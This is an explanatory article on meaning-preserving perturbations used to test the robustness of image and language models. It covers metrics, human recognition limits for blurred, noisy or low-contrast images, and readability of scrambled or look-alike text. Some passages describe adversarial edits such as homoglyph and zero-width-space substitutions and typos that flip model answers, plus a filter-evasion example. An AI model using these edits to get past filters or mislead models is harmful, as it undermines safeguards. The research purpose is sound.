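# Meaning-preserving perturbations in robustness tests of text and image models

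## What counts as a change that keeps the meaning, and how does it test a model?

A meaning-preserving perturbation is a deliberate change to a picture or text that still lets people recover the content a task depends on. Researchers use such changes to test the robustness of artificial intelligence (AI) models, which is roughly how well a model keeps giving right answers when its input gets worse. For example, they blur a photograph or misspell a question, then compare the model's answer with the one it gave to the original. Most benchmarks, the standard test sets researchers use to compare models, contain clean pictures and tidy sentences, whereas in real use cameras can ice over and people often type in a hurry.

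Suppose a program adds a layer of frost to a photograph of a car. The frost hides part of the bodywork, but anyone looking at the picture still sees a car, so "car" is still the right answer. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, altered photographs of cars in this way and seven others. People have no trouble with the eight examples, but ResNet50, a widely used image classifier at the time, failed on three.

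In *perturber*, Tran (2026) gives a text counterpart. The multiple-choice question "Which is a chemical change?" became "hWahc is a chemical change?" The answer options and the right answer, frying an egg, stayed the same. A language model that had picked frying an egg before the typing error now picked crushing a piece of bread.

### Four standards for keeping the meaning

It is harder to say what exactly has to stay the same. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022), in *A.I. Robustness*, surveyed 380 papers and found the notion of robustness itself ill-defined. "Meaning-preserving" has the same trouble, because studies use it for at least four standards:

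- The change is invisible: people cannot tell the altered item from the original.
- The change is visible, but people can recover the content.
- The correct label, meaning the right answer to the task, stays the same.
- The whole meaning stays the same.

A change can be obvious and still keep the meaning. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match, cropping the picture or re-filming it from a television screen so that an automatic filter does not recognise it. Viewers notice the change at once, but they can still follow the fight.

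A change can leave an image clear but still alter its correct label. A 6 turned upside down is as sharp as before, but the correct label is now 9. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), a paper on training image classifiers, excludes rotation for a set of digit pictures for this reason. It also excludes sideways shifts, since an 8 that slides half out of the frame can look like a 3. Whether the label stays the same also depends on the question being asked, so *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (2026) defines label-preserving changes for a picture and a question together. For example, masking the background is safe for a question about the colour of a car, but not for one about the building behind it.

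A change can also keep the label while altering the meaning. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, replaced the names of the characters in school maths problems and called the result meaning-preserving. The answer stays the same, but the problem now describes a different person, which would be a mistake in a translation. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, needed the strictest standard because they worked on machine translation. They proposed that people rate each pair of sentences on a six-level scale, from completely different in meaning to essentially equal and well formed. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) similarly requires reworded benchmark questions to keep their truth-conditional meaning, so the new wording must be true in the same circumstances as the old.

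Whether an altered text passes depends heavily on whether it must keep only its label or its whole meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people about short reviews in which programs had replaced words to mislead a model. People gave the expected label, positive or negative, to 71.86% of the altered reviews, compared with 88.78% of the untouched ones. They suspected that a computer was involved in 60.33% of the altered reviews and 21.43% of the untouched ones. When they compared an altered review with its original and rated whether the meaning had survived, the average was only 2.11 on a scale from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

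*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the expected answer stay the same and that the information a person needs to reach it survive. This combination seems right for most robustness tests. Requiring changes to be invisible would rule out frost and typing errors, which these tests are meant to study, and requiring the whole meaning to survive is stricter than necessary for a maths problem. Requiring only that the label stay the same is too weak, because a photograph of a car blurred to a grey smear is still labelled "car".

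### From clean item to score

A test starts with a clean item and its correct answer. Researchers alter the item at a chosen severity, meaning how strong the change is. People then check that the correct answer hasn't changed. The model responds to both versions, and the researchers score its responses.

Brittlebench takes its clean items from existing benchmarks. For the typing-error test, a program gives each word an even chance of an error. Romanou and colleagues had three experts check samples of the four riskiest alterations: typing errors, deleted small words, merged words and split words. The experts judged whether each altered question had lost anything crucial to its answer. The same check using GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, rejected five of 2,400 questions. In those five, the alteration had affected something essential, such as the phrase "greater than" or a small word that relates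 two quantities.

The experts compared the altered question with the original, and a reader who has the original can decipher almost any garbled word. Their verdict is therefore good evidence that the right answer has not changed, but weaker evidence that a reader could find it from the altered text alone. When Dyrmishi and colleagues collected labels, they avoided this problem by not showing any participant both versions of a text.

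In some recent tests, no people check the items. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, turned 100 school maths problems into 4,473 test items, using automatic checks, many of them by a language model, to decide which items to admit. The procedure also measures the severity of each change after generating it. If the generator is asked for a level 3 change but produces a level 2 change, the item counts as level 2. This pipeline is cheap and repeatable, but it depends on the model's judgments of altered text matching people's.

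A control that changes the meaning is also useful. *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* describes one in which the experimenter removes the part of the picture that holds the evidence. The model's support for the correct answer should then fall. If it does not, the model was not relying on that evidence.

### Accuracy, accuracy drop and consistency

Accuracy on altered items is the share of them that the model gets right. The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy on altered items, in percentage points. Both figures are necessary because a model that falls from 95% to 85% has a larger drop than one that stays at 80%, but is still more accurate on altered items.

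Prediction consistency is the share of items for which the model gives the same answer before and after the change, whether or not that answer is right. An item whose answer changes is a flip. The invented results below, for ten multiple-choice questions, show why the accuracy drop cannot replace prediction consistency.

| Item | Right answer | Answer to clean item | Answer to altered item | Result |
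|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | right both times |
| 2 | A | A | A | right both times |
| 3 | D | D | D | right both times |
| 4 | C | C | C | right both times |
| 5 | A | A | A | right both times |
| 6 | B | B | D | right, then wrong |
| 7 | C | C | A | right, then wrong |
| 8 | D | A | D | wrong, then right |
| 9 | A | C | A | wrong, then right |
| 10 | C | B | D | wrong both times, with different answers |

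The model scores seven out of ten on both the clean and the altered items, so its accuracy drop is zero. But its answer changes on five items, which makes its prediction consistency only 50%.

Real tests also show that accuracy can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. When Tran swapped easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", each model's accuracy hardly moved, but about fifty of its answers changed. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested models that locate items in screenshots. A change of visual style flipped 698 of 4,680 predictions, 378 for the worse and 320 for the better, and the net effect on accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

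Changes like the one on item 10 matter too. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) reports that two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same perturbation. Accuracy fell less for Qwen (6 points) than for GPT (8 points) because Qwen more often changed from one wrong answer to another.

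Flip rates from different studies are not always comparable. Han and colleagues, for example, count a flip only when a right answer turns wrong, which would give two flips in the table instead of five. High consistency also doesn't mean that a model is accurate, since a model that answers "A" to everything is perfectly consistent. And the perturbation doesn't cause every flip, because a language model may answer the same question differently on two runs.

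Romanou and colleagues compress many perturbations into one figure, the brittleness score. Write Y = 1 for a right answer and Y = 0 for a wrong one. The variance of Y over all items and versions then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between the items' average scores + average variance within items

The between-item part of the variance reflects differences in difficulty between questions. The within-item part reflects questions that the model gets right in one version and wrong in another. Brittleness is the within-item part divided by the total variance. In the table, 70% of all answers are right, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Items 6 to 9 each have a within-item variance of 0.25 and the other six have none, so the average is 0.10. Brittleness is therefore 0.10 / 0.21, or about 48%, even though accuracy did not change. Because Romanou and colleagues ran each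 question only once per version, they treat the within-item part as an upper limit on the variance that the perturbations cause.

### Average-case and worst-case tests

The results also depend on who or what picks the perturbation. A distortion is a perturbation of a picture that the tester chooses without reference to any model, such as blur, noise or frost. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a well-known set of fifteen distortions at five severities each. Tests of this kind are average-case tests. For a model f, a picture x with right answer y, and a distortion c, they estimate

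average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

which is the chance of a right answer when the distortion is an ordinary one.

An adversarial perturbation is a change found by searching for one that makes a particular model fail. Worst-case tests use such searches, usually with a limit on the size of the change, and count an item as a failure if any permitted change makes the model fail. Worst-case and average-case results can differ widely. If the rules permit a hundred alterations of every picture and the model fails on exactly one of them each time, its average-case accuracy is 99% and its worst-case accuracy is zero. The average is more informative for a camera in bad weather, but the worst case matters more for a filter that someone is trying to get past, because that person needs only one alteration that works.

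Worst-case tests need particular care because they rely on a size limit, instead of a human check, to ensure that a change keeps the meaning. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. A model that still answers "3" passes the test even though its answer is wrong.

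A small change means different things for images and text. An image model receives pixel values, which are numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. A program can change these by any amount, including amounts too small to see. A language model receives tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. As Michel and colleagues point out, readers generally notice a change to even one character, so text has few equivalents of the faint pixel change. The exceptions in Tran's catalogue exploit how text is encoded, by replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic letter that looks identical or by putting zero-width spaces between letters. These edits change the tokens the model receives but not how the word looks to a reader.

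Typing errors have a similar effect, since they can break a familiar word into rare fragments. But the number of tokens does not explain the failures. In Tran's examples, a doubled space lengthened one question from seven tokens to nine, while typing "off" for "of" left another at twenty tokens. The model's answer went wrong both times.

### Why people are the reference

Most of these tests assume that a change that does not affect a person's decision should not affect the model's, a principle Hu and colleagues state for machine vision. Testers can use it to decide how severe to make a change. The principle sets only a minimum, so a model may still read pictures that people cannot. Conversely, when a change does alter what people see, as with the 3 that became a 5, the model's answer should change too. Tramèr and colleagues counted a picture's label as changed only when at least 70% of their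 human labellers agreed on a new one.

The main objection is that human judgment does not determine the right answer to every task. The answer to a maths problem follows from arithmetic, even if most readers get it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues mention malware, where an attacker can rewrite a harmful program freely as long as it still works, and human perception may play no part.

Hu and colleagues limit their claim to systems that automate tasks people normally perform, such as driving, and within that limit it is hard to fault. It also applies to the maths problem if we consider the wording of the question separately from its answer. Arithmetic determines the answer to a given problem, but only readers can judge whether a misspelled text still states that problem. The claim does not cover malware, because the way to find out whether an altered program still works is to run it.

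## How much can a picture be degraded before people stop recognising it?

Testers who use people as the reference for a robustness test need to know when people begin to fail. Researchers measure this by showing people increasingly distorted photographs and counting the correct answers. The limit depends on the type of distortion, how long people can look and what they have to decide. In the best-known experiments, people who saw a photograph for a fifth of a second still recognised about 60% of objects when the contrast was reduced to a tenth of normal.

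### A forced choice between sixteen categories

Most of the human data come from forced-choice tests, in which a person must pick one answer from a fixed list. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) used sixteen everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair and oven. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 fine categories, including over a hundred dog breeds. Few people know that many breeds, so the researchers merged the fine categories into broad ones.

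Each trial lasts 2.2 seconds. The person looks at a small square for 300 milliseconds and then sees the photograph for 200 milliseconds. A patch of random noise, called a mask, replaces it for another 200 milliseconds. The person then has 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen icons and must guess if unsure. Nobody sees the same photograph twice, so remembering a clear version cannot help.

The brief viewing and the mask are meant to make the comparison with models fair. The image classifiers in these experiments process a picture in a single forward pass, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later stages of vision to earlier ones. The mask limits that feedback as far as an experiment can. The results therefore describe recognition at a glance, and people might do better with more time.

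With sixteen options, guessing is right 1 time in 16, or 6.25% of the time. As the picture is degraded further, accuracy typically follows an S-shaped curve. It stays nearly flat while the picture is clear, then drops steeply, and levels off at 6.25% once people get nothing useful from the picture.

The number of options also affects what a score means. Suppose people recognise a share k of the pictures and guess at the rest. With n options, their accuracy is

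accuracy = k + (1 − k)/n

If people guess at random when they don't recognise a picture, an accuracy of 60% means that they recognised about 57% of the pictures when there were sixteen options, but only 20% when there were two.

### Human accuracy under noise, blur and low contrast

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) published a testing program called modelvshuman, along with 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 datasets. Twelve of the datasets apply a distortion such as noise, blur, low contrast or rotation, most of them at several severities. The other five change the picture's style, for example by turning it into a sketch or a silhouette. Everyone in an experiment saw the same pictures, unlike in 2018, so researchers can check whether two people fail on the same ones.

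Geirhos and colleagues chose to test only four people in each of the twelve distortion experiments, collecting more than a thousand answers from each person, so that they could control the screen, the viewing distance and the timing in a darkened laboratory. They also tested everyone's eyesight first. However, a sample of four gives little information about how much the general population varies.

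The three distortions in the table below work as follows:

- For noise, a program turns the picture grey and cuts its contrast to 30%. It then adds a random amount between −w and +w to the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).
- For blur, it replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. The setting is the standard deviation of the weights, in pixels, on pictures 224 pixels wide.
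- For contrast, it squeezes all brightness values towards mid-grey. At 10% contrast, black becomes 0.45 and white becomes 0.55.

| Distortion | Setting | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (width w) | 0 | 80.5% |
| | 0.1 | 75.1% |
| | 0.35 | 45.6% |
| | 0.6 | 16.8% |
| Blur (pixels) | 5 | about 63% |
| | 7 | about 59% |
| | 10 | about 38% |
| | 15 | about 20% |
| | 40 | chance |
| Contrast | 10% | about 60% |
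| | 5% | about 35% |
| | 3% | about 15% |
| | 1% | chance |

The noise figures come from *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), which tested five people. They got only 80.5% right even without noise, but those pictures were already grey and low in contrast. In the same researchers' contrast experiment, people got between 91% and 94% right at full contrast.

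The blur and contrast figures are estimates based on statistical tests of the modelvshuman answers. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) calculated the probability of getting so many answers right at each severity by guessing alone. Four people each completed 1,280 trials spread over eight severities, giving 640 answers per severity. For a blur of 10 pixels, the probability was about 4 × 10⁻¹²³, which corresponds to roughly 245 right answers out of 640, or 38%.

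A common summary of such a curve is the severity at which people get half the answers right. Geirhos and colleagues estimated this 50% point in 2017 by drawing a straight line between the two nearest measurements. The same method gives a 50% point at a blur of about 8.3 pixels, a contrast of about 8%, and a noise width a little below 0.35.

The 50% point is useful for comparing observers, but it is too lenient a limit for meaning-preserving perturbations because people miss half the pictures at that point. A noise width of 0.1, which lowers people's accuracy by about five percentage points, is much easier to defend.

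Accuracy above chance is an even weaker standard. Xu and colleagues examined 65 conditions, each one distortion at one severity, and found human accuracy significantly above chance in 54, including a contrast of 3%, at which people recognise very little. With 640 answers, guessing gives 40 correct on average, and about 55 correct are enough to make luck an unlikely explanation, so an accuracy of roughly 9% can be significantly above chance. When scoring models, Geirhos and colleagues exclude every setting at which people average below 20%, including noise widths of 0.6 and 0.9, blurs of 15 and 40 pixels, and contrasts of 3% and 1%.

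People may tolerate more degradation when they can look for as long as they like. Dodge and Karam (*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, 2017) asked 15 people to sort photographs of dogs into ten breeds, with no time limit and with example pictures on the screen. On clean pictures, people took a median of six seconds and got 92.9% right. In preliminary tests, accuracy was still high under noise with a standard deviation of 100, so the researchers tested noise up to 200, far above the range in earlier experiments. Accuracy fell faster with increasing blur than with increasing noise.

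Their procedure probably overstates how well people recognise degraded pictures, however. Each picture first appeared at the highest severity, which prevented people from remembering a clearer version, and a milder version followed only if the person answered wrongly. A right answer counted for all the milder versions too, even if it was a lucky guess. Someone who guessed afresh each time would have a 10% chance of being right at the highest of the five severities but would be credited with about 41% at the lowest, since 1 − 0.9⁵ is 0.41.

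### Why a distortion's own setting is a poor scale

Judging by their accuracy, people find a blur of 7 pixels about as hard as a contrast of 10%. The settings in the table can't be compared directly because they have different units. Accuracy also doesn't fall at a constant rate as a setting changes. Human accuracy drops by about 4 points when blur increases from 5 to 7 pixels, and by about 21 when it increases from 7 to 10.

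The same setting can also affect different pictures differently. Hu and colleagues give the example of brightening, which washes out the objects in a photograph that is already bright but can make them easier to see in a dark one. A test at "brightness level 3" therefore mixes pictures that have become harder to recognise with pictures that have become easier. Similarly, a 10-pixel blur that ruins a small picture may hardly show in a large one.

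### Visual change and the human-tolerated range

Hu and colleagues address this with a score called visual change, which they calculate from the original picture and the altered one. It is based on Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a measure of image quality that uses the statistics of natural scenes to estimate how much of the original's visual information survives. VIF is 1 when the altered picture is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as information disappears. The score is

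visual change = 1 − VIF

with two exceptions, both of which count as 0. One is a change too faint for people to see, which the researchers detect with a second measure, the Visual Signal-to-Noise Ratio. The other is a change that improves the picture, in which case VIF rises above 1. A dark photograph that becomes clearer when brightened thus scores 0, while a pale one that loses detail gets a positive score.

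VIF suits distortions that weaken a picture's signal or add noise to it, such as blur and changes in contrast, brightness or colour. It is not designed for changes that move parts of the picture, such as turning it upside down.

People can sometimes recognise an image even when its visual-change score is high. In the researchers' examples, a brightened car scores 0.507 and a blurred car scores 0.985, and people can recognise both. The score measures lost visual information, and people need very little visual information to recognise a car. Researchers therefore have to use human experiments to find out how much loss people tolerate.

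About 2,000 people took part in these experiments online. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers tested eight transformations: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour change. For each one, they made 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet pictures, spread over the full range of visual change. Five people judged each picture, which gave 80,000 answers. No participant saw two versions of the same picture.

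The human-tolerated range is the range of visual change over which people's performance does not drop significantly. To estimate it, Hu and colleagues

1. sort the pairs by visual change and divide them into intervals of equal width;
2. calculate people's accuracy in each interval and smooth the results with a curve;
3. use a statistical test to find where accuracy falls below its level on the original pictures.

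They then repeat the procedure for the consistency of people's answers. Because people are not perfectly consistent even when a change is tiny, the baseline here is their consistency on the 5% of pairs with the least visual change.

| Transformation | Limit for correctness | Limit for consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
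| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

For frost, people's accuracy holds up to a visual change of 0.84 and their consistency up to 0.91. Accuracy can fall before consistency does if the number of changed answers stays the same but more of them go from right to wrong. For changes in contrast, answers become less consistent long before accuracy drops. Some of these gaps may be noise in the estimates.

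The limits for correctness range from a visual change of 0.48 for colour jitter to 0.98 for blur, so visual change does not measure difficulty directly. Using a single cut-off for all distortions would be a mistake, because a visual change of 0.7 is within the limit for blur but well above it for colour jitter.

The limits also depend on the pictures. When Hu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with CIFAR-10, which has much smaller, coarser photographs, the frost limit for correctness fell from 0.84 to 0.61. But two random subsets of the ImageNet pictures, each with 60% of them, gave curves that statistically matched the full results. The researchers conclude that testers can reuse a limit for new pictures of the same kind but need new human data for a different kind of picture or a different task.

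Two features of the method probably make the limits generous. First, telling cars from everything else is easier than choosing among sixteen categories, and someone who recognises nothing still gets half the answers right. Second, a real drop in accuracy can be too small to be statistically significant. If people get 95% right on the originals, a test at the usual 5% level detects a fall of nearly 4 points with 100 answers in an interval, and a fall of just over 1 point with 1,000. A larger experiment could therefore produce a lower limit even if people recognised the pictures equally well. Fixing the acceptable loss in advance, for instance at 2 points, would avoid this.

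### The human difficulty score

Xu and colleagues take a more direct route and define severity by what a distortion does to people's accuracy. Their measure, which they call the OOD score (for "out of distribution"), is here called the human difficulty score. It first converts each person's accuracy a into a logit:

logit(a) = ln( a / (1 − a) )

Accuracies on clean pictures bunch up just below 100%, and the logit spreads them out. A fall from 95% to 90% changes the logit by 0.75, while a fall from 55% to 50% changes it by only 0.20. The first fall is also larger relative to the error rate, which it doubles, while the second raises the error rate by about a ninth.

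The score is then an effect size known as Glass's delta:

score = (mean logit on distorted pictures − mean logit on clean pictures) / standard deviation of the clean logits

Suppose people get 95% right on clean pictures and 60% on distorted ones, and the logits for clean pictures have a standard deviation of 0.5. The logits of the two accuracies are 2.94 and 0.41. The score is (0.41 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −5.1, so accuracy on the logit scale is about five standard deviations lower for distorted pictures than for clean ones. A more negative score means the pictures are harder to recognise.

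The researchers divided by the spread on clean pictures alone, which puts every distortion on the same scale. If they had also included the spread on distorted pictures, a distortion that affected some people much more than others would have seemed milder than it was.

In the modelvshuman data, the clean logits come from 28 results, four people in each of seven undistorted conditions. Their mean is 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and their standard deviation is 0.28. With that baseline, average accuracies translate into approximately these scores:

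| Accuracy | Human difficulty score |
|---|---|
| 89% | 0 |
| 80% | −2.7 |
| 60% | −6.2 |
| 38% | −9.4 |
| 20% | −12.6 |
| 6.25% (chance) | −17.3 |

The score depends on who provides the baseline. In the example above, replacing the spread of 0.5 with the real 0.28 changes the score from −5.1 to −9.1, although the accuracies are the same. A more varied group of participants would have a larger spread, which would make every distortion look milder. Scores from different laboratories are therefore comparable only if their baselines are similar, and reporting the plain accuracies as well would help.

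Xu and colleagues sorted the conditions into groups by fitting a mixture model, which treats the scores as a blend of several bell-shaped clusters. Four clusters fitted best:

- The reference group contains clean pictures and very mild distortions.
- In the near group, accuracy is moderately lower.
- The far group is a transitional zone in which accuracy declines at different rates for different distortions.
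- In the extreme group, people are at chance. It consists of exactly the 11 conditions that failed the test against guessing.

Distortions that look very different can be equally hard for people. A blur of 5 pixels removes fine detail, while a high-pass filter at setting 1 removes broad shading and leaves mainly edges, yet people get slightly more than 60% right on both. A test can therefore use these two conditions to compare a model's performance on distortions that are equally difficult for people.

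People's mistakes also become less alike as pictures get harder. In the near group, people tend to miss the same photographs and often give the same wrong answer, as if the distorted picture resembled a particular alternative. In the far group, they share fewer mistakes. In the extreme group, their mistakes show almost no agreement beyond chance, which supports leaving those pictures out of comparisons with models.

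The boundaries between the groups are less certain. The far group is spread out, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small number of conditions in that range, and a different choice of severities might move its boundaries. The data are also noisy at the mild end. For a distortion that displaces small parts of the picture, the weakest setting differed significantly from the clean baseline, but the next stronger setting did not. Such reversals are expected with four people per condition.

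Visual change is measured for each picture, so once people have set the limit for a distortion, a program can screen thousands of new test items. The human difficulty score measures people's performance directly and can be compared across distortions, but it is an average over all the pictures in a condition, so it doesn't show which photographs brightening made easier to recognise and which it made harder. A careful test would use human accuracy to choose the limits and visual change to apply them to each picture.

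### When a slight further cut ends recognition

The smooth curves above average over many photographs, and recognition of a single picture can end much more abruptly. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016), in *Atoms of Recognition in Human and Computer Vision*, searched for the smallest pieces of a photograph that people can still recognise. They started with a picture of an object and made five slightly reduced versions, four by trimming it and one by lowering its resolution. If people recognised a reduced version, the researchers reduced it again. A piece counted as minimal when more than half the viewers recognised it but no more than half recognised any of its five reductions.

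The share of people who recognised the object fell by about 71 percentage points on average between a minimal piece and its slightly reduced version. The search was designed to find sharp drops, so this figure does not describe a typical crop, but it shows that such drops exist. It is also consistent with the S-shaped curves, because if each photograph suddenly becomes unrecognisable at a different severity, the average over many photographs will still decline smoothly.

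Ullman and colleagues also showed the same pieces to computer models, found a much smaller drop in recognition, and took this as a sign that people and models recognise objects differently. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, found that the comparison was flawed because human answers had guided the search for the pieces. The pieces were therefore minimal for people, but there was no reason to expect a model's limit to be the same. When Funke and colleagues searched using a neural network's own answers, the network showed a large drop too.

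## How much can the spelling and look of text be altered before people stop reading it?

People usually slow down before they start misreading badly spelled text, whereas they start to give wrong answers when a picture gets worse. Experiments on altered text therefore have to separate reading speed from legibility, which is whether a literate reader can work out what words the text contains. In the experiments below, people understood sentences about as well as usual when every longer word had two letters swapped. They also restored at least 93% of the characters when a program had tried to replace four in five with look-alikes. Fully scrambled words and altered numbers were much harder for them.

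### Swapped letters

*Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006) recorded the eye movements of 30 students as they read 80 sentences. The altered sentences had two neighbouring letters swapped in every content word longer than four letters, which was about 40% of all words. One version read "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help." Other versions swapped the first two letters or the last two.

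| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute | Loss of speed | Extra reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | problem | 255 | none | none |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 | 11% | 12% |
| End | problme | 189 | 26% | 35% |
| Beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 56% |

Comprehension questions followed 30% of the sentences, and the students answered them with high accuracy, but half of the students said they had not understood a few words. The slowdown would probably have been larger if every word had contained a swap.

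Replacing letters disrupts reading far more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced a word's inner letters ("pncblem" for "problem"). It tripled when the new inner letters looked different ("prkylem") and quadrupled when dissimilar letters replaced the first ones ("fyoblem"). Comprehension suffered too, except with similar-looking inner letters. Readers therefore cannot rely on context alone, because if they could, it would hardly matter whether letters were swapped or replaced.

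Warrington, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading*, repeated the swapping experiment with 20 young adults and 20 people aged 65 or over. Both groups found swaps at the beginning of a word hardest and swaps inside it easiest. They answered 94% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and were no less accurate on altered sentences than on normal ones.

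Afterwards the participants reread the sentences and circled any word they did not understand. Of the 40 participants, 31 circled none of the words with swapped letters, and nobody circled more than two. On average they circled nine of ten random strings such as "eoynam", so the low counts for swapped letters were not simply due to reluctance to circle words. The result for swapped letters is better than the students' reports from 2006, perhaps because people had a second look at each sentence. The swaps were also fairly mild, since none produced another real word or crossed the boundary between two meaningful parts of a word. Rayner and colleagues report that crossing such a boundary makes a word harder to identify, so "susnhine" is harder than "sunhsine".

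Single sentences with a few errors might be easier to read than a long text full of them. Hahn, Bisk and colleagues (2019), in *Character-based Surprisal as a Model of Reading Difficulty*, tested long texts with 16 people and twenty newspaper articles averaging 323 words. Either 10% or 50% of the words contained an error, which was a swapped pair of letters or a real writer's misspelling. After each article, people answered a four-option question. They got 72% right, compared with 70% for different readers who saw the same articles without errors in an earlier experiment.

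People spent about 11% longer on words with errors than on correct ones (342 milliseconds against 307). In the articles with more errors, they also spent about 7 milliseconds longer on correctly spelled words when first reading them. Hahn and colleagues suggest that readers use the preceding words to predict the next one, and errors make those predictions less reliable.

### The claim that only the first and last letters matter

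Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at Nottingham found that scrambling the middle of words had little effect on skilled readers' understanding. In September 2003, a scrambled paragraph spread across the internet, claiming that Cambridge University had found that people can read a word without difficulty as long as its first and last letters are in place. Nobody at Cambridge had done such research. Matt Davis, of the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, reports that the idea goes back to Rawlinson's thesis.

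Davis shows why the general rule is wrong with news sentences that all obey it. One begins:

> A vheclie epxledod at a plocie cehckipont near the UN haduqertares in Bagahdd

Most readers will get through this quickly. Another begins:

> A dootcr has aimttded the magltheuansr of a tageene ceacnr pintaet

The first is "A vehicle exploded at a police checkpoint near the UN headquarters in Baghdad", and the second is "A doctor has admitted the manslaughter of a teenage cancer patient". Scrambling the first sentence kept letters in roughly the correct half of each word, but scrambling the second did not.

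The paragraph from 2003 was easy to read for other reasons too. In one of its sentences, 8 of the 15 words were intact, because the rule can't change words of three letters or fewer. Most of these were words such as "the" and "and", which preserve the grammar and help readers guess what comes next. The scrambled words mostly contained swaps of neighbouring letters, such as "porbelm" for "problem", which is easier to read than "pborlem". Many also kept roughly the sound of the original, as "toatl" does for "total", unlike "ttaol".

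The rule makes some words indistinguishable, such as "salt" and "slat", but this is a small problem. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted such cases in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. Only 1,372 of its 1.09 million distinct word forms share their first letter, last letter and set of inner letters with another form. Some of these, including "form" and "from", are very common, so together they account for about 2.5 million of the corpus's roughly 100 million words. The rest of the sentence nearly always makes clear which word is meant. When Sperduti and Moreo hid each such word and had a language model choose between the candidates from the surrounding text, it chose correctly 96.6% of the time.

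A scrambled word that is hard to read usually has only one solution, so the difficulty is in finding it. In a four-letter word, the two inner letters can only swap places. The five inner letters of "problem" have 120 possible orders, and the ten inner letters of "manslaughter" have about 1.8 million.

Words are harder still to read when their first and last letters are moved too. Eger and Benz (2020), in *From Hero to Zéroe*, catalogued ten changes to characters, including missing vowels ("dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss" for "Adversarial attacks are harmless"), missing final letters and phonetic spellings. They mostly inferred from earlier reading research, rather than their own tests, that people could read the altered text, and they included full scrambling only for completeness. Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021), in *BERT-Defense*, asked 27 people recruited online to restore sentences altered in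 these ways. The participants struggled with full scrambling but did better with phonetic spellings such as "Ae man izz dreyvinn a cahar".

### Characters replaced by look-alikes

The 1975 result for "pncblem" suggests that people can cope with wrong letters if they look enough like the right ones. Computers offer many more look-alikes than the alphabet does, because Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, covers most of the world's scripts. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, wrote a program that goes through a text and replaces each character with a chosen probability. They compared three ways of finding replacements:

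- The image-based method draws every character as a picture of 24 by 24 pixels and picks from the 20 whose pixels are most similar. It may replace an "h" with a "b".
- The description-based method uses the official names of characters. For "a" it picks any character whose name describes a small letter A, such as one with an accent.
- The easy method adds a fixed mark above or below each letter, so that "c" becomes "ĉ".

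Six university employees and students, all native or near-native English speakers, then typed what they thought the original sentences were. Eger and colleagues used 60 to 120 sentences per condition. They counted the character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn each typed sentence into the original, then divided by the length of the longer of the two. The result is roughly the share of characters that people got wrong.

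Even at a replacement probability of 80%, people recovered at least 93% of the characters on average with every method. Added accents made almost no difference. People reproduced 75% of the sentences with added accents perfectly, compared with 72.5% of unaltered sentences. People make typing errors and use different quotation marks even when copying clean text, so an imperfect copy doesn't prove that someone misread the original.

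A sentence with a character score of 93% can still lose part of its meaning. If the sentence has 60 characters, about four are wrong, and these could be four harmless slips or one lost word. The score also weights every character equally, although some matter much more to the meaning.

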